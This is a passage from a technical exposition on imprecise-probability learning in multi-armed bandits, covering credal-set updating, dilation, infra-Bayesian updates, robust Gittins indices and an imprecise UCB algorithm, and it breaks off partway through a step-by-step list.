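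Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, showed that this learning can fail when observations are sometimes wrong. In their example, someone starts with the Dirichlet priors and uses a medical test, whose error rates are known exactly, to learn what share of a population has a disease. If both error rates are positive, however small, the probability that the next person is ill can still be anywhere between 0 and 1, no matter how many people take the test.

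The same would happen to a bandit agent whose sensor misreported one reward in a million. With a perfect sensor, a single success proves that B's mean isn't 0, so even priors concentrated near 0 must shift. If the sensor can err, it can report a success even when the mean is 0, so for any record of successes, the set contains a prior so concentrated near 0 that, under its posterior, they were probably all sensor errors. Statisticians usually ignore such a tiny error rate because it would make almost no difference with a single ordinary prior.

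Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is doubtful for real applications, and suggest starting from beliefs that are still weak but somewhat stronger than near-ignorance. For arm B, keeping t between 0.05 and 0.95 is enough to make the interval shrink even with a faulty sensor. The interval then starts at [0.05, 0.95] instead of [0, 1].

### Evidence that widens the interval

Updating every prior can also widen an interval, whatever the agent observes. An example is the earlier bet on urn II, where a fair coin chooses the colour. Before the toss, the bet wins with probability exactly 0.5. Once the agent sees the coin, the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, whichever side came up.

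This effect is called dilation, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed it in the 1990s. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as the updated interval containing the old one for every possible observation. In an extreme two-coin example from *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, a probability of exactly one half becomes the interval [0, 1] whichever side comes up.

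Dilation is awkward for an agent that is supposed to explore, because it can give information a negative value. Seeing the coin lowers the value of the 100-dollar bet from 50 dollars to 40, so a maximin agent would pay almost 10 dollars not to look. The ambiguity was already there, but the bet was hedged against it until the agent saw the coin.

The reverse of dilation, where every possible observation moves both ends of the interval inward, can't happen in a simple experiment. Under each prior, the probability of an event is an average of its possible updated probabilities, so at least one observation must leave the upper end at least as high as before, and at least one must leave the lower end at least as low. In the Dirichlet model, one success raises the lower end to 0.33 but leaves the upper end at 1, while one failure lowers the upper end to 0.67 but leaves the lower end at 0. *Constriction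 for sets of probabilities* (2023) looks for update procedures that do guarantee a narrower interval, partly in response to dilation.

### Dropping priors that explain the data badly

The priors that block learning fit the data extremely badly, but Bayes' rule alone never removes them, so Epstein and Schneider add a test. After every observation, the agent divides the probability that each prior assigned to the data so far by the highest probability that any prior assigned to them. It keeps only the priors for which this ratio is at least some cutoff between 0 and 1, and updates those by Bayes' rule. A cutoff of 1 keeps only the best-fitting priors, while a cutoff near 0 removes almost none.

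With this test, the set that allowed every weight from 0 to 1 can narrow as observations arrive. If the cutoff is 0.1, seven successes and three failures remove every prior that gave the mean 0.7 a weight below about 0.07. This puts B's expected reward between 0.57 and 0.70, whereas plain updating would have left it between 0.3 and 0.7.

The agent repeats the test on the whole history after each observation, so a dropped prior can return. Suppose the set has only two priors, one that puts all its probability on a success rate of 0.3 for B and another that puts it all on 0.7. The agent drops the 0.3 prior once B has three more successes than failures, because the likelihood ratio in favor of 0.7 is then (7/3)³, or about 12.7. If B fails on the next play, the ratio falls to about 5.4 and the agent restores the 0.3 prior.

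With one such prior for every possible mean, the agent keeps an interval around B's average of roughly

average ± √(−2 ln cutoff) × standard error

With a cutoff of 0.1, this interval is about 0.60 to 0.79 after 70 successes in 100 plays, and about 0.69 to 0.71 after 7,000 in 10,000. Unlike the Dirichlet interval, it shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, so it is a much better basis for deciding when to explore.

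The test covers more when the environment itself is ambiguous. In Epstein and Schneider's changing urn, where only the ball decided by a coin toss stays the same, the agent has to test complete theories, which combine a prior with a guess about the other four balls at every past draw. An observation can then create ambiguity about something that wasn't ambiguous before. The agent starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 that the coin ball is black, but after one black draw that probability is anywhere from 0.57 to 0.67, because the draw is weaker evidence if most of the other balls were black too.

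Suppose 60 per cent of all draws are black. The coin ball may be black and the other balls evenly mixed on average, or it may be white and every administrator may have put in the maximum of three black balls. The test eventually eliminates the second theory, which the agent would otherwise take as seriously as the first forever. Epstein and Schneider prove that if the observed frequencies converge, one value of the constant feature explains them best, and the priors that allow this value don't give it arbitrarily small weights, then all surviving posteriors concentrate on that value.

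Other tests can leave ambiguity in place even with a single fixed urn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* builds such a model to fit experiments in which people kept making ambiguity-averse choices, so it is a poor template for an agent that is meant to learn.

### From a cutoff to a confidence set

Unlike Epstein and Schneider's cutoff, which is a matter of taste, a confidence set comes with a limit on how often the agent will drop the true hypothesis. *Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2025) reviews a way to build a confidence set that stays valid however the agent decides when to stop collecting data, which suits a bandit agent that chooses its next play by looking at its results. For each hypothesis, the agent keeps a score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a true hypothesis's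 score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. So if the agent drops each hypothesis when its score reaches 20, it keeps the true one over the entire run with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

To test whether B's mean is 0.7, the agent can multiply the score by 5/7 after each success and by 5/3 after each failure. These factors are the likelihood ratios of a mean of 0.5 against a mean of 0.7. If the mean is 0.7, the expected factor is 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1, as required. The score typically reaches 20 after about 34 plays if B succeeds half the time, and after about 12 if B succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

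Martin also shows how to use incomplete prior knowledge, expressed as a credal set. The agent raises the scores of values that its knowledge makes implausible, so it can drop them sooner. The guarantee then covers only situations compatible with that knowledge. Confidence sets are also central to IUCB, Kosoy's optimistic algorithm for set-valued hypotheses.

### Carrying forward what did not happen

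None of this addresses the problem of the agent that paid not to see a coin. That agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the plan it judges best in advance differs from the one it judges best after an observation. Bayes' rule prevents this when there is a single prior, but with a set of priors the worst case can change after an observation, because the distribution that is worst for the whole plan may not be worst for the part that remains.

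Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision in which hypotheses are sets of distributions judged by their worst case, repairs this by remembering the value of the branches that the observation ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implemented the update for small problems. Each element of the set is a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by a weight and b is a constant. The value of a plan under the pair is its expected reward under m, plus b. At the start, the weight is 1 and b is 0. After an observation, the agent replaces each pair:

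(m, b) → (m × L, b + expected value of (1 − L) × g under m)

Here L is 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for all others, and g is the reward that the agent's plan earns in each history. The agent removes the histories that disagree with the observation from m and adds the reward it expected from them to b. It then shifts and rescales all the values in the same way, which doesn't change how the options rank.

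In the urn bet, the plan was to bet on red after heads and on black after tails. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the urn has 40 red balls, the tails branch would have been worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 dollars. If it has 60 red balls, that branch would have been worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 dollars. The agent now compares the two colours:

| Choice after heads | 40 red balls | 60 red balls | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
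| Red | 20 + 30 = 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 50 |
| Black | 30 + 30 = 60 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 40 |

The bet on red is still worth 50 dollars, so the agent sticks to its plan. It also has no reason to toss the coin again, since that would guarantee only 45 dollars.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, motivates the constant with an example in which it changes the agent's choice. The agent sees a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

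Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly sensible. If the agent also says "tails" on heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so it is guaranteed 0.5. If it says "heads" on heads, the expected rewards are 1 and 0.25, so it is guaranteed only 0.25. But if the agent sees heads and only updates each environment by Bayes' rule, either answer gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent. If the second environment gave 0.1 instead of 0 for "heads", the agent would even prefer "heads", which it rejected when planning. With the constants 0.5 and 0.25 included, the agent again compares guarantees of 0.5 and 0.25 and says "tails".

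An agent can normally update its beliefs without knowing what it will want later, but this consistency requires a constant that depends on the reward function and on what the agent would have done in the other branches. When the set has only one element, the constant adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four two-armed bandits, where their agent behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian one.

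The update doesn't make an agent learn if its original plan gave it no reason to. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the two arms' success probabilities could change at every step, within [0.3, 0.7] for one arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the other. Their agent always played the second arm, and would have even if the first had succeeded more often for a long time. They consider this correct because, under these assumptions, past rewards don't constrain the next one.

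Epstein and Schneider avoid dynamic inconsistency in a different way. After every possible history, their agent has a set of probabilities for the next observation, and it evaluates plans by assuming the worst case at each step. The worst case can then be different after each observation. In the urn bet, the urn could hold 40 red balls after heads and 60 after tails, so the bet would be worth 40 dollars even before the toss. The toss doesn't change that value, so ordinary updating causes no conflict. This suits the floor reading, where the probabilities can change in every round, but it ignores a real hedge when the urn's mix is fixed.

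### Hypotheses that contain one another

In the floor reading, an agent cannot simply give H1 (a floor of 0.3 for B) and H2 (a floor of 0.7) prior weights and choose between them using Bayes' rule. The rule needs a single probability for the data under each hypothesis, and a set-valued hypothesis gives a range.

One option is to use the highest probability in the range. Since H1 contains H2, the highest probability under H1, L1, is never below the highest under H2, L2. If H2 starts with a share w, its new share is

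w × L2 / (w × L2 + (1 − w) × L1)

which is at most w. No data can raise H2 above its starting share. Suppose the agent starts with equal shares and assumes for simplicity that B's probability is constant. After 70 successes in 100 plays, both hypotheses fit equally well and the share of H2 stays at 0.5. After 60 successes it falls to 0.09.

The result is worse if the probability of success can differ from round to round, as the floor reading allows. Under either hypothesis, a probability of 1 then best explains a success, so successes favour neither hypothesis. The lowest probability allowed best explains a failure, so a failure has probability 0.7 under H1 and 0.3 under H2, and each failure favours H1 by a factor of 7/3. With a cutoff of 0.1, a likelihood test of the Epstein–Schneider kind would drop H2 after three failures, even if B had succeeded on the other 97 of 100 plays.

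The agent could instead keep every combination of prior and likelihood. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the resulting range. To find the highest possible posterior for a hypothesis, it uses the highest likelihood for that hypothesis and the lowest for its rivals. If H1 and H2 start with equal shares, the formula puts the share of H2 between 0.41 and 0.77 after one success. Because both hypotheses allow B to pay for certain, a failure can have probability 0 under either, so after one failure the range is 0 to 1 and later observations cannot narrow it.

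The underlying mistake is to treat H1 and H2 as mutually exclusive when both can be true. Appel and Kosoy therefore compare sets with a one-sided distance. The distance from one set to another is the largest gap between any distribution in the first set and the closest distribution to it in the second. The distance from H2's set to H1's is 0 because H1 allows every distribution that H2 allows, but the distance from H1's set to H2's is positive. Their method also replaces Bayes' rule with an estimator modeled on a betting market.

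Data can still refute H2, which is enough for a bandit agent. The score for a mean of 0.7 works unchanged for H2. A success probability above 0.7 only makes the score-raising factor of 5/3 rarer, so the score can't be expected to grow under H2, however nature picks the probabilities. The agent can act on H2 until the score reaches 20 and then fall back on H1. Kosoy and Pathak's learner likewise starts with a small set of possible average outcomes and enlarges it when the average over a block of plays falls outside it. If nature always stays within a smaller set than the true one, the learner never discovers the true set, but it loses nothing as a result.

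### Signs of a failing update

An interval may stop shrinking because the agent has learned all it can, as with the changing urn, or because the set contains priors that no data can move. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) studies when repeated updates settle on a fixed set, but settling doesn't prove that the agent has learned anything, since a completely vacuous set is stable from the start. In the fixed-mean reading, a designer can test for immovable priors by running the update on artificial rewards that have a known mean and include any sensor errors. If the interval doesn't close in on that mean, the priors are the cause.

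A narrow interval can also be a warning sign. If the Dirichlet interval is 0.699 to 0.701 after 1,000 plays and the next 100 plays average 0.4, B's mean almost certainly isn't fixed, and the agent should model the variation with a set-valued hypothesis. Occasional widening is less worrying. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, the interval shrank during a run of black draws and widened again after a single white one. To detect dilation before making an observation, the agent can compute the interval that would follow each possible outcome and check whether all of them are wider than the current interval.

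Whether the agent notices that all its hypotheses are wrong depends on the test. Suppose it considers only the means 0.3 and 0.7, and B pays 50 times in 100 plays. A test that compares the hypotheses with each other keeps both, because they fit equally badly. Such a test can never empty the set, since the best hypothesis always passes. But both means score about 6,000, far above the cutoff of 20, so the confidence set is empty. This is useful information, but it leaves the agent with no hypothesis to act on. A designer can prevent this by adding the hypothesis that B pays at least 0 on average. No data can rule it out, and an agent left with only that hypothesis plays A.

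## What a maximin agent does without an exploration rule

The simplest way to act on a set of priors is to play the arm with the highest lower expectation in every round and add nothing to encourage exploration. In the running example, arm A pays with probability 0.5, and arm B pays with a fixed probability of either 0.3 or 0.7. If the priors give 0.7 a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, B's lower expectation is 0.38, so the agent plays A. A's rewards carry no information about B, so the set of priors never changes and the agent plays A forever. If B's mean is 0.7, the agent loses an average of 0.2 per round.

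A better updating rule doesn't help, because the agent never plays B and so has no observations of it to update on. A Bayesian agent also plays A forever if it considers only the next reward and gives 0.7 a weight below one half. But it can avoid this by planning ahead, since a few trials of B might lead to thousands of better rewards. Whether planning ahead also helps a maximin agent depends on which priors are in its set.

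### Planning ahead

An agent that plans ahead compares whole plans, each of which specifies an arm for every possible history. Suppose its set includes every weight on 0.7 from 0 to 1. One of these priors is certain that B's mean is 0.3. Under that prior,

expected total reward = 0.5 × T − 0.2 × expected number of plays of B

so any plan that might try B, even once, guarantees less than always playing A. A longer horizon makes no difference, because under this prior there is nothing good to discover.

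The agent can reject very good plans for this reason. Suppose it could play B until B's failures outnumber its successes by eight, and then switch to A for good. If B's mean is 0.3, the switch comes after 20 plays on average, and the plan earns an average of 4 less than always playing A. If B's mean is 0.7, the probability of ever switching is (3/7)⁸, or about 0.001, so over 10,000 rounds the plan earns nearly 2,000 more on average than always playing A. The maximin agent still rejects the plan because its worst-case expected total is 4,996, compared with 5,000 for always playing A.

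Over many rounds, an agent that minimises its largest regret instead tries B and uses the results. Always playing A has a regret of 2,000 if B's mean is 0.7, while the eight-failure plan has a regret of about 2 if the mean is 0.7 and 4 if it is 0.3. If there were only one round, the agent would just toss a coin to choose between the arms.

A maximin agent that plans ahead explores if every prior in its set gives the better mean some minimum weight. If the weights range from 0.2 to 0.8, the prior with weight 0.2 is the worst for every plan, because every plan earns at least as much when B's mean is 0.7 as when it is 0.3. The agent therefore plans exactly like a Bayesian with that prior, and the eight-failure plan guarantees it about 5,396.

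The minimum weight can be tiny. Suppose the agent leaves B as soon as failures outnumber successes. Trying B then loses 0.5 on average if B's mean is 0.3 and gains about 1,143 if it is 0.7, so it raises the guarantee if every prior gives 0.7 a weight of at least about 0.0004. The required weight falls in proportion to 1/T. Piatti and colleagues recommended starting from beliefs somewhat stronger than near-ignorance so that the agent can learn from its data. Here, such beliefs also give the agent a reason to collect data.

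Under the floor reading, a maximin agent that combines H1 and H2 into a single set never tries B, however long the horizon. H1 requires only that B's expected reward be at least 0.3 in every round, so the worst case is always 0.3, whatever rewards B has given before. Adding H2 doesn't change this worst case, because H2 is contained in H1.

### Gittins indices for ambiguous arms

Economists and operations researchers have mostly studied planning in bandits where later rewards count for less. A reward t rounds ahead counts β^t times as much as an immediate one, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The classic solution is the Gittins index, which scores an arm by its rewards and by the agent's freedom to leave it if it disappoints:

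index = highest value, over all rules for when to stop playing the arm, of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of plays before stopping)

In the ordinary theory, always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal, provided the arms are independent and each changes only when the agent plays it. Arm A's index is 0.5. B's index depends on how much weight the prior gives to a mean of 0.7:

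| Weight on 0.7 | Expected reward of B | Index of B, β = 0.9 | Index of B, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

One way to extend the index to a set of priors is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every play. The robust index is the largest amount for which some stopping rule gives the total discounted reward, after the subtractions, a lower expectation of at least 0. With a single prior, this is the ordinary index.

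If the weight on 0.7 may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, B's robust index is the value in the row for 0.2. With β = 0.9, that is 0.48, so the agent plays A. With β = 0.99, it is 0.64, so the agent tries B even though B's lower expectation for a single round is 0.38. Ambiguity lowers the index, but being free to leave a bad arm raises it, and raises it more for a more patient agent. If the set includes a weight of 0, though, the index is 0.30 no matter how patient the agent is.

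In 2022, Cohen and Treetanthiploet proved a version of the index theorem for nonlinear expectations, a class that includes lower expectations. The theorem requires a strong form of independence between the arms. It also uses a weaker definition of optimality than usual, because an agent with a set of priors may come to prefer a different plan as it learns.

*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) also extends the theorem to sets of priors, and shows that ambiguity about an arm makes the agent less willing to try it, while ambiguity about the other arms makes the agent more willing. In the table, widening the weight from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8 lowers B's index at β = 0.9 from 0.61 to 0.48, so the agent chooses A instead.

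Li points out in *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity* that risk usually has the opposite effect. Suppose B's mean were 0.1 or 0.9, each with probability exactly 0.5. B's expected reward would still be 0.5, but its index at β = 0.9 would rise from 0.61 to 0.81, because the agent would gain more from a good arm and could quickly leave a bad one. Li suggests that ambiguity may explain why people experiment so little with new technologies and consumer products.

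An agent with a set of priors can be less willing to try an arm than a Bayesian with any prior in the set. Li shows that, in general, the robust index is at most the lowest of the ordinary indices for those priors, and gives an example in which it is strictly lower. Each ordinary index uses the stopping rule that suits its own prior, whereas an agent with a set of priors needs one rule that performs well under all of them. A designer therefore can't always replace the set with its most pessimistic prior, although this works for arm B, where the same prior is the worst for every stopping rule.

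The index theorem can fail when an adversary takes all the arms into account. Kim and Lim (2016), in *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, studied an agent that distrusts its model and plans against an adversary who can alter the reward distribution to minimise the agent's expected total profit. Under the adversary's worst response, the arms are no longer independent, and index policies are not optimal.

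The worst case for one arm can depend on what the other arms pay. Suppose that after the agent has played an arm once, nature can either make it pay a steady 0.5 per round, or let it be worth 1 per round with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. If the agent has no other arm, the gamble is worse for the agent, since it averages 0.4. But if another arm pays 0.4, the agent can switch to it when the gamble fails, so the gamble is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the steady 0.5 is worse. The index can account for an alternative with a constant payoff, such as A, but when several arms are uncertain, the value of the alternatives changes as the agent learns.

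Chen and Urgun (*Schedules and Prioritization*, 2026) attribute such links to ambiguity about all the arms jointly, and conclude that an index policy is optimal if the ambiguity is confined to each arm separately. But in the example above, nature's options concern only one arm, and which option is worst for the agent still depends on the other arm. With several ambiguous arms, it is safer to treat a robust index as an approximation.

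Moderate distrust of the model can improve an agent's actual performance as well as its worst-case guarantee. Kim and Lim derived performance bounds for a robust version of the Gittins index and tested it on a web page design problem. When the agent's model was wrong, the robust index produced higher rewards than the ordinary one, and those rewards varied much less.

### People who explore too little

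People in laboratory bandit experiments also try unfamiliar options less often than they should. Anderson's (2001) doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, reported three experiments on why. In one, subjects choosing among uncertain options recognised that information was valuable but experimented less than was optimal. Trials cost nothing and the payoffs were equally risky throughout, so neither cost nor differences in risk could be the main reason. In another, subjects reported their own Gittins indices so that Anderson could test whether they gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Their bias towards the present changed over time, which the standard model of present bias does not allow.

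The remaining experiment tested ambiguity aversion, which Anderson defines as a dislike of uncertainty about an option's average payoff. Ambiguity-averse people should undervalue the information they get by trying an option, but should pay more than others to be told its true mean. Anderson (2012) reports that, on six two-armed bandits, subjects' indices were significantly lower than optimal and they were willing to pay significantly more than was optimal to learn the true mean. Risk aversion and a bias towards the present don't explain this combination.

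The evidence for ambiguity aversion is incomplete. According to the thesis, the subjects' errors changed with the length of the bandit but not with small changes in the mean and variance of the payoffs, although the theory predicts that they would. Anderson therefore thinks the subjects also used mental shortcuts.

A strict maximin agent can be more extreme than these subjects. If its set of priors includes the one that puts probability 1 on B's mean being 0.3, it won't give up any reward to learn the true mean, because in the worst case it learns that the mean is 0.3 and plays A anyway.

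### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built an agent of this kind and measured what its caution gains and costs. In each round, their infra-Bayesian agent computes the lower expectation of every policy it considers and follows the one with the highest. It updates with the rule that carries forward the value of branches that did not happen, and it has no exploration rule. (They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor anticipates the agent's choice.)

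When the agent's belief had only one member, a uniform prior over a grid of success probabilities, its regret and choice probabilities were identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior. Any difference in the other experiments therefore comes from the belief having more than one member. It also follows that the infra-Bayesian update adds no exploration by itself, so this agent would stay with A forever if a greedy Bayesian would.

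In the interval bandit, the success probabilities change within [0.3, 0.7] for arm 1 and [0.4, 0.8] for arm 2. The maximin agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that the success probabilities were at one corner of the allowed region, and some of these agents play arm 1. Always playing arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 per round compared with the better arm, while always playing arm 2 can lose at most 0.3.

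This is a weak test of the advantage of sets, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also play arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues note. Maximin also isn't the best rule for limiting regret here. By the formula for minimax regret with two options, an agent that plays arm 2 with probability 0.625 limits its expected regret to about 0.19 per round, as long as nature's choice cannot depend on the draw.

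The trap bandit is more informative because the agent can learn something in it. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the arm that gives 1 more often is also a trap, which occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary prior probabilities to which arm gives a reward more often, but none to whether the world is safe or risky. It evaluates each arm under both possibilities and uses the lower value. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky, which is right in some runs and badly wrong in others. Some act greedily, and the others use Thompson sampling.

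| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
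| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trap went off in 1 per cent of plays. In a risky world, playing the trapped arm therefore has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds matches playing the trapped arm once and then avoiding it.

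The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps playing the trapped arm because its rewards are high until the trap goes off. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 plays is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which is close to the observed rate of 65 per cent. So if the agent discovers the trap, it usually does so by setting it off. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior does hardly better.

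In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6. An agent that played the worse arm in all 100 rounds would have a regret of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so in the median run the agent played the better arm only once. The agent learns which arm gives rewards more often, but then avoids that arm because it would be the trap in a risky world. The arm it settles on behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, so the agent can never learn from its rewards that the world is safe. The same thing happens in the running example, where the agent learns nothing about B from A's rewards. The regret grows by 0.4 with every further round, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear.

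The comparison with the badly wrong prior makes the infra-Bayesian agent look better than it might against a sensible Bayesian. Once an agent knows which arm pays more often, playing it gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. On average, it is therefore better to avoid this arm if the chance of a risky world is above

0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6) = 4 per cent

A Bayesian agent that assigned equal probability to the two kinds of world would also avoid the trap. The advantage of the infra-Bayesian agent is that its designer doesn't have to supply such a probability, which there may be no good way to estimate.

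### When the caution is right

In the interval bandit, not exploring is reasonable because there is nothing to learn, so trying arm 1 would only be a bet on favorable rewards.

Caution is also right when a trial can do much more harm than a better arm could make up for. In the trap bandit, a 4 per cent chance of a risky world is enough to justify avoiding the better-paying arm. If a trial could kill a patient or put the agent in a state it can never leave, the threshold may be far lower. A designer who can't be confident that the chance of disaster is below the threshold has a good reason to accept the regret of a maximin agent.

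Neither reason applies to arm B in the fixed-mean reading. A trial of B lowers expected reward by at most 0.2, its results are informative, and the agent can return to A at any time. A designer can make a maximin agent try B by removing the priors that give 0.7 almost no weight and letting the agent plan over the whole horizon. In the floor reading, even these changes don't work if the agent takes a single worst case over everything it considers possible. It has to keep H1 and H2 as separate hypotheses so that it can act on H2's higher floor until the data rule out H2.

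## Upper confidence bounds over set-valued hypotheses

An agent that keeps H1 and H2 apart needs a rule for choosing which of them to act on. Ordinary UCB acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not ruled out. A set-valued hypothesis, however, covers good and bad environments alike, so the agent must also decide what to assume within each hypothesis. The adapted rule is to be optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature does under it:

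1. For each remaining hypothesis, find the arm with the highest lower expectation. This lower expectation is the hypothesis's maximin value.
2. Select the hypothesis with the highest maximin value.
3. Play its best arm, and drop any hypothesis that the results rule out.

If every credal set contains a single distribution, there is nothing to be pessimistic about, and the rule becomes ordinary optimism.

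In the running example, arm A achieves the maximin value of 0.5 under H1, and arm B achieves the maximin value of 0.7 under H2. The agent therefore acts on H2 and plays B until the data rule H2 out.

An agent that was also optimistic within each hypothesis would keep playing B even after dropping H2, because H1 allows B's reward to be as high as 1. If B's reward then stayed at 0.3, the results would still fit H1, and the agent would lose 2,000 in reward over 10,000 rounds. An agent that was pessimistic about everything would never try B.

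The mixed rule works because poor results can refute a hypothesis that sets too high a minimum on average reward. The benchmark for maximin regret is the true hypothesis's maximin value. As long as the true hypothesis is in the confidence set, the hypothesis the agent acts on has a maximin value at least that high. If the outcomes fit the hypothesis the agent acts on, the agent earns at least the benchmark on average. So if it earns less over enough outcomes, it can drop that hypothesis.

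### What it costs to try B

Suppose B pays 0.3 on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n rewards between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For a two-sided test with a 1 per cent error rate, the margin is

√(ln 200 / (2n)) = √(2.65 / n)

H2 fails the test when B's average falls below 0.7 by more than this margin. With an average of 0.3, that happens after about 17 plays. Each play yields 0.2 less reward than A would, so the trial gives up about 3.4 in total.

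In the floor reading, nature can change B's payoff at any time, perhaps by paying well first to win the agent's confidence and badly afterwards. The agent can guard against this by testing B's average over all its plays so far. As long as H2 survives, B's total reward after n plays is at least 0.7n − √(2.65n). The benchmark under H1 is 0.5n, so

shortfall against H1 ≤ √(2.65n) − 0.2n

The right-hand side is largest at about 17 plays, where it is 3.3, and becomes negative after 66. The play that rules out H2 can add at most 0.5 to the loss. So trying B loses at most 3.8, whatever the order of the good and bad rewards.

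For example, suppose B's reward averages 0.9 for 1,000 plays and 0.3 afterwards. The agent stays with B for about 670 of the bad plays, since the earlier rewards hold up the average. Compared with A, it loses about 133 on those plays, after gaining 400 on the good ones. Nature can keep the agent on B after the rewards drop only by first giving it gains that exceed the later losses.

The test doesn't need a fixed mean. Under H2 the expected reward is at least 0.7 in every round, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends the margin to rewards whose expected values depend on the history. Because this bound holds in every round, a designer could also test the most recent plays separately. The agent would then detect the change sooner, but the extra tests would increase the chance of a false alarm.

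A 1 per cent test carries too great a risk of false alarms. If H2 is true and the agent drops it early, the agent loses almost 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. A 1 per cent chance of that loss adds about 20 to expected regret, much more than the 3.4 at stake if H2 is false, and the agent repeats the test after every play. A better choice is an error rate of 1/T² per test, or one in 100 million here. The agent then drops a true H2 with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, which adds at most 0.2 to its expected regret. If B yields 0.3, the trial now takes about 60 plays, and the agent loses at most 12.5. Over a million rounds this bound rises only to about 18, because it grows with the logarithm of T.

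### Feedback beyond the reward

With two arms and two hypotheses, this test is all the agent needs. Kosoy designed IUCB, short for imprecise UCB, for problems with infinitely many hypotheses and possibly infinitely many arms. It relies on the agent seeing an outcome that can include more than the reward. For instance, the traffic controller sees how many people drove to the beach and how many to the cinema, as well as how long everyone waited.

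A variant of arm B has a lamp that lights with a fixed but unknown probability θ. The reward is 1 when the lamp lights; otherwise, nature chooses a reward of 0 or 1. B's floor, its worst-case expected reward, is therefore θ. An agent can never establish such a floor from rewards alone, but if it also sees the lamp, it can estimate θ like any other probability. If the lamp lights in 70 of 100 plays, θ is probably close to 0.7, whatever nature chooses in the other 30.

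The lamp turns an inequality (B pays at least θ) into an equation (the lamp lights with probability θ). Kosoy's analysis needs equations, as the second of its four assumptions states:

1. A hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome for each arm. Nature may use any distribution with a permitted expected outcome.
2. The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does.
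4. A finite number of parameters identify each hypothesis, and they enter the equations linearly. Every hypothesis allows at least one possible outcome for each arm.

The first assumption is less strict than it looks, because a designer can add coordinates to the outcome. If the outcome includes the square of the reward, a hypothesis about expected outcomes can also fix the expected square. With rewards between −1 and 1, fixing the expected square at 0.04 allows any mean reward from −0.2 to 0.2, so the hypothesis specifies the typical size of the rewards but not their sign. Adding the square doesn't help when rewards are always 0 or 1, because those numbers equal their own squares.

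If the agent sees only the reward, the second assumption means that each arm has either one possible mean or a vacuous credal set, because a linear equation in a single number either fixes the number or doesn't constrain it. Kosoy's theorem therefore doesn't cover H1 and H2, although the simple test handles them well.

### IUCB step by step

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
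2. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and the arm that achieves it.
3. Play that arm repeatedly, and keep the average of the outcomes since this cycle of plays began.
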